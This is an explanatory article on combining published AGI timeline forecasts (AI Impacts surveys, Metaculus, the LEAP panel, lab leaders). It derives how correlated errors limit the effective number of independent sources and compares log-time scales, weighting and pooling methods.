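# How many independent sources stand behind a pooled AGI timeline forecast

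## The forecasts being combined and how to read them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Nobody knows when such a system will arrive, and a minority of researchers think it already has. Published forecasts come mainly from surveys of AI researchers, online forecasting platforms, standing panels of experts and practised forecasters, and the leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Here, a *source* is one published forecast. To get a single answer, one has to combine several sources into a *pooled distribution*, which is one probability distribution over arrival dates.

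Combining forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel, but it helps much less when the sources tend to make the same errors. The *effective number of sources* is the number of independent sources that would give the same precision as the correlated ones being combined. For four forecasts, it could be as high as four or barely more than one. Estimating it first requires knowing what the four forecasts are, and they differ more than their headline years suggest.

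### Who answers, and what they are asked

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues. Its main question is about *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the design described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Some respondents name the years for fixed probabilities, and others name the probabilities for fixed years. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's pairs and aggregate the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. An AI Impacts median therefore already pools many individual forecasts before anyone adds it to another pool.

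*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, a survey of 2,778 researchers. Their aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives the new median as 2042, down from 2061 in 2016. The analysis covers 1,580 respondents, and the response rate was about 10%. AI Impacts suspects that the sample includes too few people from the frontier companies, which publish less and less in the venues the sample is drawn from.

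Cybernews ran a newer but small poll, questioning 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Two thirds of the respondents therefore thought that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. The poll used a looser definition of AGI, as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person would. The percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities that any one person assigned, and they don't give a median arrival date in the way that the AI Impacts results do.

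Metaculus is a platform where anyone can enter a probability distribution, revise it later and see the aggregate. Its main AGI question is when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Manifold, a rival platform, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with the same criteria. A single unified system must meet four conditions, which include general robotic ability and passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes this definition as too strict because it requires robotics, which lags, and too lax because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

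The most recent Metaculus reading has a median of 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between 26 March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,900 people had contributed. The reading is undated, but judging by the number of forecasters, it is from 2026, and probably from after February, when 80,000 Hours recorded a median of 2033. A separate question about "weakly general" AI, with easier conditions, has a median of 3 September 2027.

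The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records at predicting near-term events). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median arrival year of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both years depend on a condition discussed below.

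80,000 Hours summarises company leaders as expecting AGI in two to five years, and notes that they see the next generation of systems before anyone else but also have funds to raise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and a month later that it would almost certainly come no later than 2030. According to an October 2025 TechCrunch headline, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, which would be a narrower system than most definitions of AGI describe. In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch charts a median and an approximate interval for Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and about a dozen other forecasters, but acknowledges that its common definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. It also observes that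 most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them.

| Source | Who answers | What is asked | Date of answers | Median | Other percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, as reported by Portfolio | 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 | 10th: 2027 (from the 2023 round, whose median was 2047) |
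| Metaculus | About 1,900 self-selected forecasters | First system to meet four conditions, robotics included | Undated, 2026 | November 2030 | 25th: March 2028; 75th: October 2036 |
| LEAP experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | Scientists, economists, policy and industry experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists (non-physical work only) | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 25th: 2039; 75th: 2065, on the same condition |
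| LEAP superforecasters, same panel | People with strong short-range records | As above | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | None reported |
| Lab leaders | Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | January–February 2025 | None; "2026 or 2027" | None; "almost certainly" by 2030 |
| Lab leaders | Altman | A "legitimate AI researcher" | October 2025 | None; "by 2028" | None |

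### What blocks a direct comparison

Differences in definition are the biggest obstacle to comparing these forecasts. In its December 2024 round, AI Impacts also asked when machines could automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence. In the 2023 round the gap was 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats that gap as an effect of framing. 80,000 Hours finds it hard to explain, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and wonders whether respondents thought the questions through. Whatever the cause, a change of wording within one survey moved the median by more than twice the 20 years that separate Metaculus from the LEAP experts. Different definitions could account for some or all of those 20 years, or they could mask a larger disagreement.

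Readers also cannot rank the definitions from easy to hard and correct for the order. The Metaculus definition requires robotics, while LEAP's excludes physical work. The AI Impacts definition requires machines to be cheaper than people, but LEAP's allows them to cost five times as much.

The LEAP year needs a second adjustment because it is conditional. The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. That implies a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. The chance reaches 50%, the unconditional median, in about 2057, based on interpolation between the published quartiles. Both figures are approximate because the calculation multiplies one group median by another. The unconditional 90th percentile falls after 2100, since there is a 20% chance of no agreement before then. Comparing LEAP's 2050 directly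 with Metaculus's 2030 ignores that 20%.

A subtler difference is that the same question concerns what panelists will *say*, and only indirectly what AI will do. Critics in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had reported answers to another question of this kind as plain probabilities, and the institute reworded its report. For AGI, the panel might not agree that a system meets the definition until some years after it does, or might never agree.

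Lab leaders pose a simpler problem because they give dates rather than probability distributions. Amodei's closest statement to a percentile is "almost certainly no later than 2030," which a reader could take as the 90th or the 99th. Anyone who assigns his forecast a variance in order to pool it is guessing how sure he was.

The forecasts were also made at different times. The AI Impacts answers were 21 months old when they were published. FutureSearch found that every forecaster on its chart who updated between January and April 2026 moved towards an earlier date, so part of the gap between an old survey and a recent platform forecast may be due to news that came out after the survey respondents answered.

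### Median, interval, variance, precision and correlation

To illustrate the statistical terms, suppose an engineer forecasts how long a bridge repair will take. She gives a 10% chance that it takes less than 8 months, a 50% chance of less than 12, and a 90% chance of less than 18. These durations are *percentiles* of her forecast. The 10th percentile is 8 months, the value with 10% of the probability below it. The *median* is the 50th percentile, 12 months. Her *80% interval* runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, or 8 to 18 months. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about one repair in five will fall outside such an interval.

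Suppose she has a colleague, and we compare both their estimates for five finished repairs with the true durations. Her errors, in months, are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. They average zero, so their *variance* is the mean of their squares, (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. *Precision* is one divided by the variance, here 0.5. His errors on the same repairs are −1, −2, 0, 2 and 1. These have the same variance and precision, so individually the two estimators are equally good.

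*Correlation* measures how far their errors move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no linear relation. When the two sets of errors have equal variances and means of zero, the correlation is the mean of the products of paired errors, divided by the variance. Here the products are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.6, so the correlation is 1.6/2, or 0.8. If a client averages the two estimates for each repair, the errors of the average are −1.5, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so adding the second engineer only reduces the variance from 2 to 1.8.

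If his errors had come in the order 1, −2, 0, 2, −1, the correlation would have been zero and the variance of the average would have been 1. So an uncorrelated colleague doubles the precision, while this correlated one adds about 11%, even though each engineer's skill is the same in both cases.

For AGI forecasts, a source's *error* is the difference between its central estimate and the true arrival time. The *error correlation*, ρ (rho), is the correlation between two sources' errors. AGI can arrive only once, so unlike with the bridges, there are no past arrivals from which to calculate ρ. We have to argue for a value from indirect evidence.

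### Why time to AGI belongs on a log scale

The engineer measured her errors in months. Measuring the errors of AGI forecasts in years seems natural but works badly, as Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast shows. Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and has published full distributions for several levels of AI. Early in 2026, his median for AI that at least equals the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. This distribution is *right-skewed*, meaning that it rises quickly to a peak and then trails off for decades.

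Counted from early 2026, his 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are roughly 1, 4 and 25 years away. The 90th percentile is therefore 21 years above the median, while the 10th is only 3 years below it. An ordinary bell curve in years with the same median and 90th percentile would have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 16 years, and would put about 40% of its probability on dates that have already passed.

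A *log-time scale* measures the time until AGI by the logarithm of years from now, so equal steps on the scale are equal ratios. Going from 1 year to 4 is a factor of 4, and going from 4 to 25 is a factor of about 6, so the two arms are now similar in length. The scale also keeps any probability from falling in the past. In the bridge forecast, 8, 12 and 18 months are evenly spaced on this scale because each is one and a half times the one before. The scale also suits the errors people make about long-range dates, since missing by five years is a large error for an event four years away but a small one for an event forty years away.

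Variance in years is also too sensitive to small probabilities of very late dates. An older reading of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), from August 2025, had a median of July 2032, quartiles of November 2027 and December 2041, and 1.4% of the probability beyond 2199. That 1.4% adds more than 300 squared years to the variance, while a bell curve with the same quartiles would have a total variance of about 110. A precision calculated in years would therefore mostly reflect the forecast for dates after 2199. On the log scale, those dates matter far less, and the quartiles are at moderate distances from the median, a factor of 3.0 below it and 2.4 above.

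The log scale also allows a rough comparison of sources that publish different percentiles. If a forecast fits a bell curve on that scale, its 80% interval is 1.9 times as wide there as the range between its quartiles. For the LEAP experts, this gives an interval from about 2034 to 2095, still conditional on arrival before 2100. For the latest Metaculus reading, if it is dated to October 2026, the interval runs from mid-2027 to about 2052, which is close to Kokotajlo's.

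The logarithmic scale leaves out respondents who think AGI is already here, because zero has no logarithm, and it also leaves out the probability that AGI never comes. Positions on the scale depend on the day from which one counts, especially for near dates. A forecast of "four years away" becomes "three" when read a year later. Kokotajlo's figures have aged in this way. His group, the AI Futures Project, reported slightly shorter timelines in August 2026 in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a further update from November, whose title puts the "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI-driven improvements in AI, in 2027. His distribution is useful here for its shape, which the other sources roughly share.

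The far end of the LEAP experts' interval is about 8 times as far away as the near end. The ratio is about 25 for Kokotajlo's interval and nearly 40 for Metaculus's. If four sources each give an interval that wide, how much narrower should the combined one be?

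## Shared error and the formula for the effective number

If four equally precise sources had independent errors, averaging them would divide the variance by four, so the combined interval would be half as wide as one source's on the log-time scale. If their errors were identical, the combined interval would be as wide as one source's. Between these two cases, the width depends on ρ.

### Agreement is not independence

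For this purpose, two sources are independent when their errors are uncorrelated. Someone who learned that one of them had put AGI too early would have no reason to expect the same of the other. (Strictly speaking, independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, but the two coincide for errors that jointly follow a bell curve.)

Sources can agree without sharing an error. Two sources may both forecast AGI in 2035 because each has good evidence and 2035 is about right, or because both read the same report and believed it. In the second case, one forecast adds little information to the other.

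Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, explains why the correlation has to be between errors and not between forecasts. Every forecast of an eruption's volume in cubic metres will be a large number, and every forecast of a dome's weekly growth in metres will be a small one, so any two volcanologists' forecasts will correlate across such questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Cooke also found that agreement is not a sign of accuracy, using 40 panels in which 698 experts had forecast 586 quantities whose true values later became known. The experts whose 90% ranges caught or missed the truth together with their colleagues' tended to be the better ones in panels that were accurate on the whole, but the worse ones in inaccurate panels.

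Suppose that AGI is 20 years away, and that four sources give 8, 10, 10 and 12.5 years. Each forecast is half the true time multiplied by 0.8, 1, 1 or 1.25. The factor of one half is the *shared error*, and the other factors are the sources' *own errors*. Averaging on the log scale gives 10 years, because the own errors cancel and the shared error remains. If AGI is instead 10 years away, the same four forecasts contain no shared error, and their average is exactly right. Nobody could tell the two situations apart from the forecasts alone, and the consensus would seem reassuring in both.

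Economic forecasts, which can be checked against outcomes, provide a real example of shared error. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, with 38 participants in an average quarter. The forecasters tended to predict too much growth going into recessions and too little during some recoveries, and the average error was largest when the pandemic struck. Adding more economists would not have helped much, since the same events surprised all of them.

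*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, quotes two writers on expert judgment, Peter Morris and Robert Winkler, who give similar reasons for expecting shared errors. Experts have often had similar training. They see much the same data, use similar methods, and read and discuss one another's reports. All of this seems likely for people who forecast AGI.

### Splitting the error

Let s be the shared error and oᵢ the own error of source i. The total error of that source is

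eᵢ = s + oᵢ

Let c² be the variance of the shared error s, and u² the variance of each source's own error. We assume that all errors average zero and that the sources' own errors are uncorrelated with s and with one another. Variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so each source's total error has variance c² + u².

To find the correlation between sources i and j, multiply their errors:

(s + oᵢ)(s + oⱼ) = s² + s·oⱼ + s·oᵢ + oᵢ·oⱼ

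The last three terms average zero, which leaves the average of s², or c². This is the *covariance* of the two errors, and dividing it by the variance gives the correlation:

ρ = c² / (c² + u²)

So ρ is the fraction of a source's error variance that it shares with the others. The two bridge engineers' errors had a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.8, so c² = 1.6 and u² = 0.4.

In a survey that runs every quarter, c² is a long-run average that statisticians can estimate, but for a one-off event like the arrival of AGI, c² has to describe how large a shared error seems plausible beforehand.

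Comparing the sources doesn't help to estimate the size of the shared error. That error moves all the forecasts by the same amount and drops out of every difference between them, so the expected variance among the forecasts is u² alone. The 20-year gap between Metaculus and the LEAP experts may therefore reflect each source's own error, or different definitions, but it isn't direct evidence about an error that both could share. Someone who trusted the sources' published intervals as a guide to total variance could subtract u² and use the remainder as an estimate of c². But those intervals are judgments too, and they could share the same overconfidence.

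### From the split to the effective number

Now take the plain average of n sources. Its error is

s + (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ)/n

The shared error appears in full, because averaging n copies of s gives s. Each own error has been divided by n, which divides its variance by n². There are n of them, so together they contribute n × u²/n² = u²/n. The variance of the average is therefore

c² + u²/n

More sources reduce only the second term. However many there are, the variance never falls below c².

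Call the effective number m. The average of m independent sources, each with variance c² + u², would have a variance of (c² + u²)/m. Setting this equal to the variance just found gives

(c² + u²)/m = c² + u²/n

Dividing both sides by c² + u² turns c² into ρ and u² into 1 − ρ:

1/m = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

and inverting this gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number is n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For the two engineers it is 2/1.8, or 1.11, which matches the 11% gain in precision calculated earlier. As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n approaches 0 and the effective number approaches 1/ρ.

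| Error correlation ρ | 4 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Even modest correlations put a low ceiling on the effective number of sources. At ρ = 0.5, four sources provide 80% of the precision that an unlimited number could. Diebold and colleagues show that adding one source to k existing ones reduces the variance of the pooled forecast by (1 − ρ)/(k(k + 1)) of one source's variance. At ρ = 0.5, the second source removes 25% of the original variance, the third 8%, the fourth 4% and the fifth 2.5%.

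Finding sources that make different mistakes can help more than adding more sources. Four sources whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 have an effective number of 2.5, which is higher than a crowd of any size can reach if its members' errors correlate at 0.5. The same formula applies within a survey. If the errors of AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the respondents would be equivalent to just under five independent ones.

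A pool with a high effective number can still be inaccurate. If c² = 1 and u² = 1, then ρ is 0.5, four sources have an effective number of 1.6, and their average has a variance of 1.25. If each source is noisier, with u² = 4, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the effective number rises to 2.5, but the variance of the average also rises, to 2. The effective number compares the pool with a single member, so it can be high because the members are noisy. Broomell and Budescu derive a similar effect in their model of how judges come to be correlated, in which less reliable judges correlate less with one another.

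### Where the formula comes from

The formula has been in the literature on expert judgment for decades, in two versions. In 1978 the psychologist Robin Hogarth asked how many experts a decision-maker should consult. As Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, recounts in a review of the field, Hogarth borrowed the theory of psychological tests, treating an expert roughly as a tester treats one item on a questionnaire. His formula predicts how well the mean judgment of J experts will correlate with the truth:

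group's correlation with truth = √J × r / √(1 + (J − 1)q)

where r is the average expert's correlation with the truth and q is the average correlation between experts. If r and q are both 0.5, four experts together reach 0.63. Dividing 0.63 by 0.5 and squaring the result gives 1.6, the same number as in the table.

Hogarth recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, with more when they differed more. That fits the formula reasonably well. At a correlation of 0.5, six sources provide 86% of the maximum precision. At 0.2, six provide only 60%, and it takes twenty to reach 83%. Alison Ashton later tested Hogarth's model on forecasts of advertising pages by managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine and found it an excellent approximation. Another 1978 study, by Libby and Blashfield, found that the first two or three forecasts delivered most of the improvement in accuracy.

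The other version starts from errors. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) modeled how to merge experts' distributions when their errors are dependent, and found the merged distribution quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker with the same error variance as a given number of correlated ones. For equal variances and equal correlations, their result is the formula derived above. They described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) reached the same formula and the same limit for experts who give probabilities of an event instead of estimates of a quantity.

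Broomell and Budescu call the Hogarth and Clemen–Winkler formulas essentially equivalent. They are equivalent algebraically, but Hogarth's correlation is between judgments and Clemen and Winkler's is between errors, so Cooke's warning about the volcanologists applies. Suppose that the true values vary from question to question with a variance of 3, and that four experts make independent errors with a variance of 1. Their judgments will have a correlation of 0.75. Using this as ρ in the error formula would give an effective number of 1.23 instead of the correct 4. A published correlation "between experts" is therefore usable here only if it is a correlation between their errors.

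*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) gives a geometric explanation based on the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures the distance between points in units of the data's own spread. Two sources' forecasts can be plotted as one point, with a source on each axis. If the sources could forecast the same true value many times, the points would form a cloud around the place where both forecasts are correct. If the true value then rose by one unit, both forecasts would rise by one unit on average, so the cloud would shift along the diagonal by √2 units.

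A change in the truth shifts the cloud of forecasts along the diagonal. The larger this shift is relative to the cloud's width in that direction, the more precisely the forecasts can locate the truth. Independent errors of equal size form a round cloud, while positive correlation stretches it along the diagonal and makes the same shift harder to detect. If each source has an error variance of σ², the cloud's variance along the diagonal is σ²(1 + ρ). For a one-unit change in the truth, the squared Mahalanobis distance is then 2/(σ²(1 + ρ)), which is 2/(1 + ρ) times the precision of one source. This factor is the effective number that the formula gives for two sources.

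### Sources of unequal quality

The derivation used the same error variance for every source. Four AGI forecasts as different as these are very unlikely to have equal error variances, so the effect of unequal variances matters.

In that case the plain average is no longer the most precise combination. A formula gives the best weights, but Morrison and Schmittlein also showed that the Clemen–Winkler approach gives bizarre results when the errors are close to perfectly dependent. Suppose two sources have error variances of 1 and 4. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the best weights are 1.57 on the better source and −0.57 on the worse one, and the combination is 1.84 times as precise as the better source alone. At a correlation of 0.99 it is 13 times as precise, so the two sources would seem to be equivalent to 13 independent sources as good as the better one.

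The algebra is correct. If the worse source's error is almost exactly twice the better source's, then doubling the better forecast and subtracting the worse one removes nearly all the error. But this only works for someone who knows the variances and the correlation almost perfectly. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) point out that Winkler's weights are optimal only if these quantities are known, and that in practice analysts have to estimate them. Laplace faced a similar difficulty in 1818, when he derived a rule for combining two estimates from the joint distribution of their errors and then concluded that it was unusable because he didn't know the distribution.

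Forecasters have mostly avoided estimating the correlations. Clemen's review cites studies by Newbold and Granger and by Winkler and Makridakis in which weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that used estimated ones. In a simulation by Bunn and Topping, assuming independence improved the combined forecast whenever the correlation was positive, the variances were roughly equal and there were fewer than 30 past observations. AGI forecasts have no past observations, so these results are a good argument for giving the sources equal or nearly equal weights.

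The choice of weights mainly affects the centre of the pooled distribution, and equal weights can give a sensible centre even when ρ is large. The calculated width depends directly on ρ, so the success of equal weights does not justify treating the sources as independent when calculating it. People who have learned that "ignoring correlations works" when choosing weights could easily apply that advice to widths, where it fails.

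Once the weights are equal, a theorem by Diebold and colleagues removes most of the difficulty with unequal variances. Take any set of N sources whose errors average zero, with any variances and any correlations. Form every possible group of k sources, average the forecasts within each group, and calculate the error variance of each average. The mean of these variances over all the groups is

(average variance / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)

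where ρ̄ is the average covariance between sources divided by their average variance. This is the earlier formula with averages in place of common values.

The proof starts from the error variance of a group's average, which is the sum of its members' variances and of all the covariances between them, divided by k². Across all possible groups, every source appears equally often, and so does every pair. Averaging over the groups therefore weights all the variances equally and all the covariances equally, so the result depends only on the average variance and the average covariance.

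Three sources are enough to check it. Let their variances be 1, 1 and 4. Let the first two have a covariance of 0.8, and let each have a covariance of 0.2 with the third. The average variance is 2, the average covariance is 0.4 and ρ̄ is 0.2. The three possible pairs have averages with variances of 0.9, 1.35 and 1.35, whose mean is 1.2. The formula gives (2/2) × (1 + 0.2), also 1.2. (The plain average of the three pairwise correlations is 0.33, and would have given the wrong answer.)

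When k equals N, there is only one group, so the formula is exact for the whole pool. Four AGI sources with unequal variances and correlations still have a single effective number, as long as they are weighted equally. A later section covers unequal correlations. For smaller groups, the theorem applies only to the average over all groups of that size. A particular pair can do much better or worse than average, as the range from 0.9 to 1.35 shows.

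Diebold and colleagues fitted the equal-correlation model to the economists' errors and found that it matched the observed gains from averaging almost perfectly. The theorem also explains this close fit. The gains depend only on the averages, so the model would have fitted just as well whatever the pairwise correlations were. The fit is therefore not evidence that all pairs of economists have equally correlated errors.

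The effective number is measured in units of an average source, so it can exceed 1 even when the pooled forecast is less precise than the best source alone. In the earlier example of two sources with variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.9, the plain average has a variance of 2.15. The average of the two variances is 2.5, so the effective number is 1.16, a small gain. But the better source has a variance of 1, so the plain average is less than half as precise as that source. If one AGI source were much better than the rest, and people knew which, they should give it most of the weight, but no source has the track record to justify that.

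### Bias and fat tails

The derivation also assumed that errors average zero. A bias of known size can be subtracted from the forecast, and Kahn's model includes a term for this. But the four sources might all lean early or late by an unknown amount, for example because they rely on the same trend in AI capabilities. In a forecast of a single event, such a bias has the same effect as shared error, so its variance belongs in c². If c² and u² are both 1 before the bias is included, and the bias has a variance of 1, then c² rises to 2, ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the effective number of sources falls from 1.6 to 1.33, and the variance of their average rises from 1.25 to 2.25.

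A bias specific to one source counts as part of that source's own error. Averaging reduces such biases only to the extent that they point in different directions.

The derivation of the formula requires the errors to have finite variances, but they need not follow a bell curve. Clemen and Winkler gave special attention to errors that jointly follow a bell curve because that case is mathematically tractable and should often be a reasonable approximation. Cooke's data show the risk of relying on that approximation. He plotted the running average of the absolute percentage errors in 10,189 expert forecasts, and it never settled down because huge errors kept turning up. In one extreme case, the average of a panel's forecasts was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. When errors have such fat tails, their variance may not exist, and the effective number is then undefined.

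Much of this comes from measuring errors in percentages. A forecast that is 100 times too high has an error of 9,900%, while one that is 100 times too low has an error of 99%. On a log scale the two errors are equal and opposite. Plausible AGI dates also range only from about a year to a few centuries away, which is far less than eight orders of magnitude. So a finite variance seems a safe assumption on the log-time scale, though a bell curve is less safe.

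Averaging won't produce a bell curve either. The central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, applies here only to each source's own error. The shared error is the same for every source, so averaging doesn't change its shape. Pooling therefore doesn't reduce any small chance that all four sources are badly wrong in the same way. A single correlation can't represent this possibility well, because jointly bell-shaped errors with a correlation below 1 become almost unrelated at the extremes. Cooke's panels give a little reassurance, since the experts' failures to capture the truth in their 90% ranges were less dependent than the errors in their medians. But those panels mostly answered questions about measurable quantities in their own fields, so it is hard to know how far the finding applies to AGI.

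### When the sources share a prior

So far the pool has contained only the sources' forecasts. This amounts to a *flat prior*, meaning that whoever combines them brings no earlier information about when AGI will arrive. Before looking at any particular benchmark, though, the forecasters themselves have a rough view of how long such technologies take, and they may well share it.

Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied this kind of dependence, in which experts' opinions overlap because part of their information is the same. The simplest version uses the rule for updating bell curves, which is that the precision of the evidence adds to the precision of the prior. Suppose that each of four sources has a precision of 1, half of which comes from a common prior and half from its own evidence, and that the four bodies of evidence are independent. Adding the four precisions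 gives 4, but that counts the prior four times. Counting it once gives

0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5

so together the four sources have 2.5 times the precision of one.

Kahn gives the corresponding rule for probabilities using *log-odds*, the logarithm of an event's odds (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). The rule adds the log-odds of the N experts and subtracts the prior log-odds N − 1 times. He notes that people often neglect the subtraction. Suppose that everyone starts with a 20% chance of AGI by a certain year, or odds of 1 to 4, and that two forecasters with independent evidence each move to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they multiply the odds by 16, giving odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Without the subtraction, the result would be 50%.

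The correct answer lies outside the range of the forecasts, and the same happens with dates. Suppose that the common prior is centred on 20 years and that four sources all forecast 10 years, each with half its precision from the prior. Each source's own evidence must then point to 5 years, because 10 is halfway between 5 and 20 on a log scale. Counting the prior once and the evidence four times on that scale gives a combined estimate of about 6.6 years, earlier than all four forecasts.

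The table gives an effective number of 1.6 for four sources in this case, not 2.5. Both numbers are correct, but they describe different procedures. Each source's error combines the error of the prior, which all the sources share, with the error of its own evidence. When half of each source's precision comes from the prior, ρ is 0.5, which gives the table's figure of 1.6. This is the precision of a plain average of the forecasts, which leaves half the weight on the prior however many sources there are. Reaching 2.5 requires removing the repeated prior, which only someone who knows that prior can do.

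The ceiling also disappears, since every new source adds evidence of its own. The corrected figure is 5.5 with ten sources and 50.5 with a hundred, whereas a plain average of the same hundred sources would still have an effective number of about 2. Much of the gain is lost if the evidence overlaps too. If the errors in the four bodies of evidence have a correlation of 0.5, the four are worth only 1.6 independent ones, and the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6, or 1.3.

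In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) propose a method that would avoid the correction altogether. They argue that groups should combine their members' evidence and not just their probabilities, because very different states of evidence can lie behind the same probability. This would be the better method for AGI timelines if it were available. But a survey median or a platform's aggregate already mixes the prior with the evidence, and each respondent probably mixed them differently. Nobody can subtract the prior the right number of times without knowing it, so for published forecasts the plain average's 1.6 is a more realistic figure than 2.5.

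## Which pooling methods assume independence

At ρ = 0.5, a plain average of four forecasts is as precise as 1.6 independent ones would be. A pooled distribution of the same four may be much narrower or much wider than that precision implies, because each pooling method sets the width differently. Multiplying the distributions assumes the forecasts are independent (ρ = 0). The usual ways of averaging them don't, but readers can still assume independence when they interpret the results.

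A simple test of whether a pooling method assumes independence is to enter every source twice. The copies add no information, so the pooled distribution should not change. If it narrows, the method is treating each entry as independent evidence.

### Multiplying the densities

Suppose n sources have errors that follow a bell curve on the log-time scale, each with variance s². For any candidate date, we can calculate how probable each source's forecast would be if AGI arrived then. If the errors are independent, multiplying these n probabilities gives the probability of seeing all the forecasts together. With a flat prior, the pooled distribution is this product, calculated for every candidate date and rescaled to total one.

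The width follows from a little algebra. The density of a source centred on mᵢ is proportional to

exp(−(x − mᵢ)² / 2s²)

Multiplying n bell curves, each with variance s², adds their exponents, so the coefficient of x² becomes n times as large. The result is a bell curve with variance s²/n. Entering every source twice would halve that variance.

A *logarithmic pool* raises each density to a weight before multiplying. The weight multiplies the exponent, so if the weights add up to W, then

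variance of the logarithmic pool = s²/W

If the total weight W equals the number of sources n, every source has a weight of 1 and the pool treats them as independent. If W = 1, the pooled interval is as wide as a single source's, however many sources there are. Setting W to the effective number of sources accounts for the dependence between them. For four sources with a correlation of ρ = 0.5, each weight is 0.4, W is 1.6 and the pooled interval is 79% as wide as a single source's.

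Multiplying densities narrows the pool by the same amount whether the sources agree or contradict each other, because the formula for the variance doesn't include the sources' centres. For example, forecasts of 5 and 50 years produce a pool exactly as narrow as two forecasts of 16 years.

Kahn gives an example with the probability of an event instead of a date. The prior is 50%, and two experts say 70% and 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, his pooled probability is 76%, a compromise. If their errors are independent, it is 88%, higher than either expert's own figure, because each has moved away from 50% for separate reasons. (The 88% includes a discount for slight overconfidence that the 76% seems to leave out. With the discount, his formula gives 74% and 88%, and without it 76% and 90%.)

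Kahn also simulated groups of up to ten experts with error correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and scored the pooled forecasts with a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Multiplication did as well as his correlation-adjusted pool when the correlation was zero, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Plain averages of the probabilities did much worse than the adjusted pool at low correlations and about as well at 0.5. The simulated experts followed the assumptions of his model, so the results show how dependence affects each method, but not how dependent real experts are.

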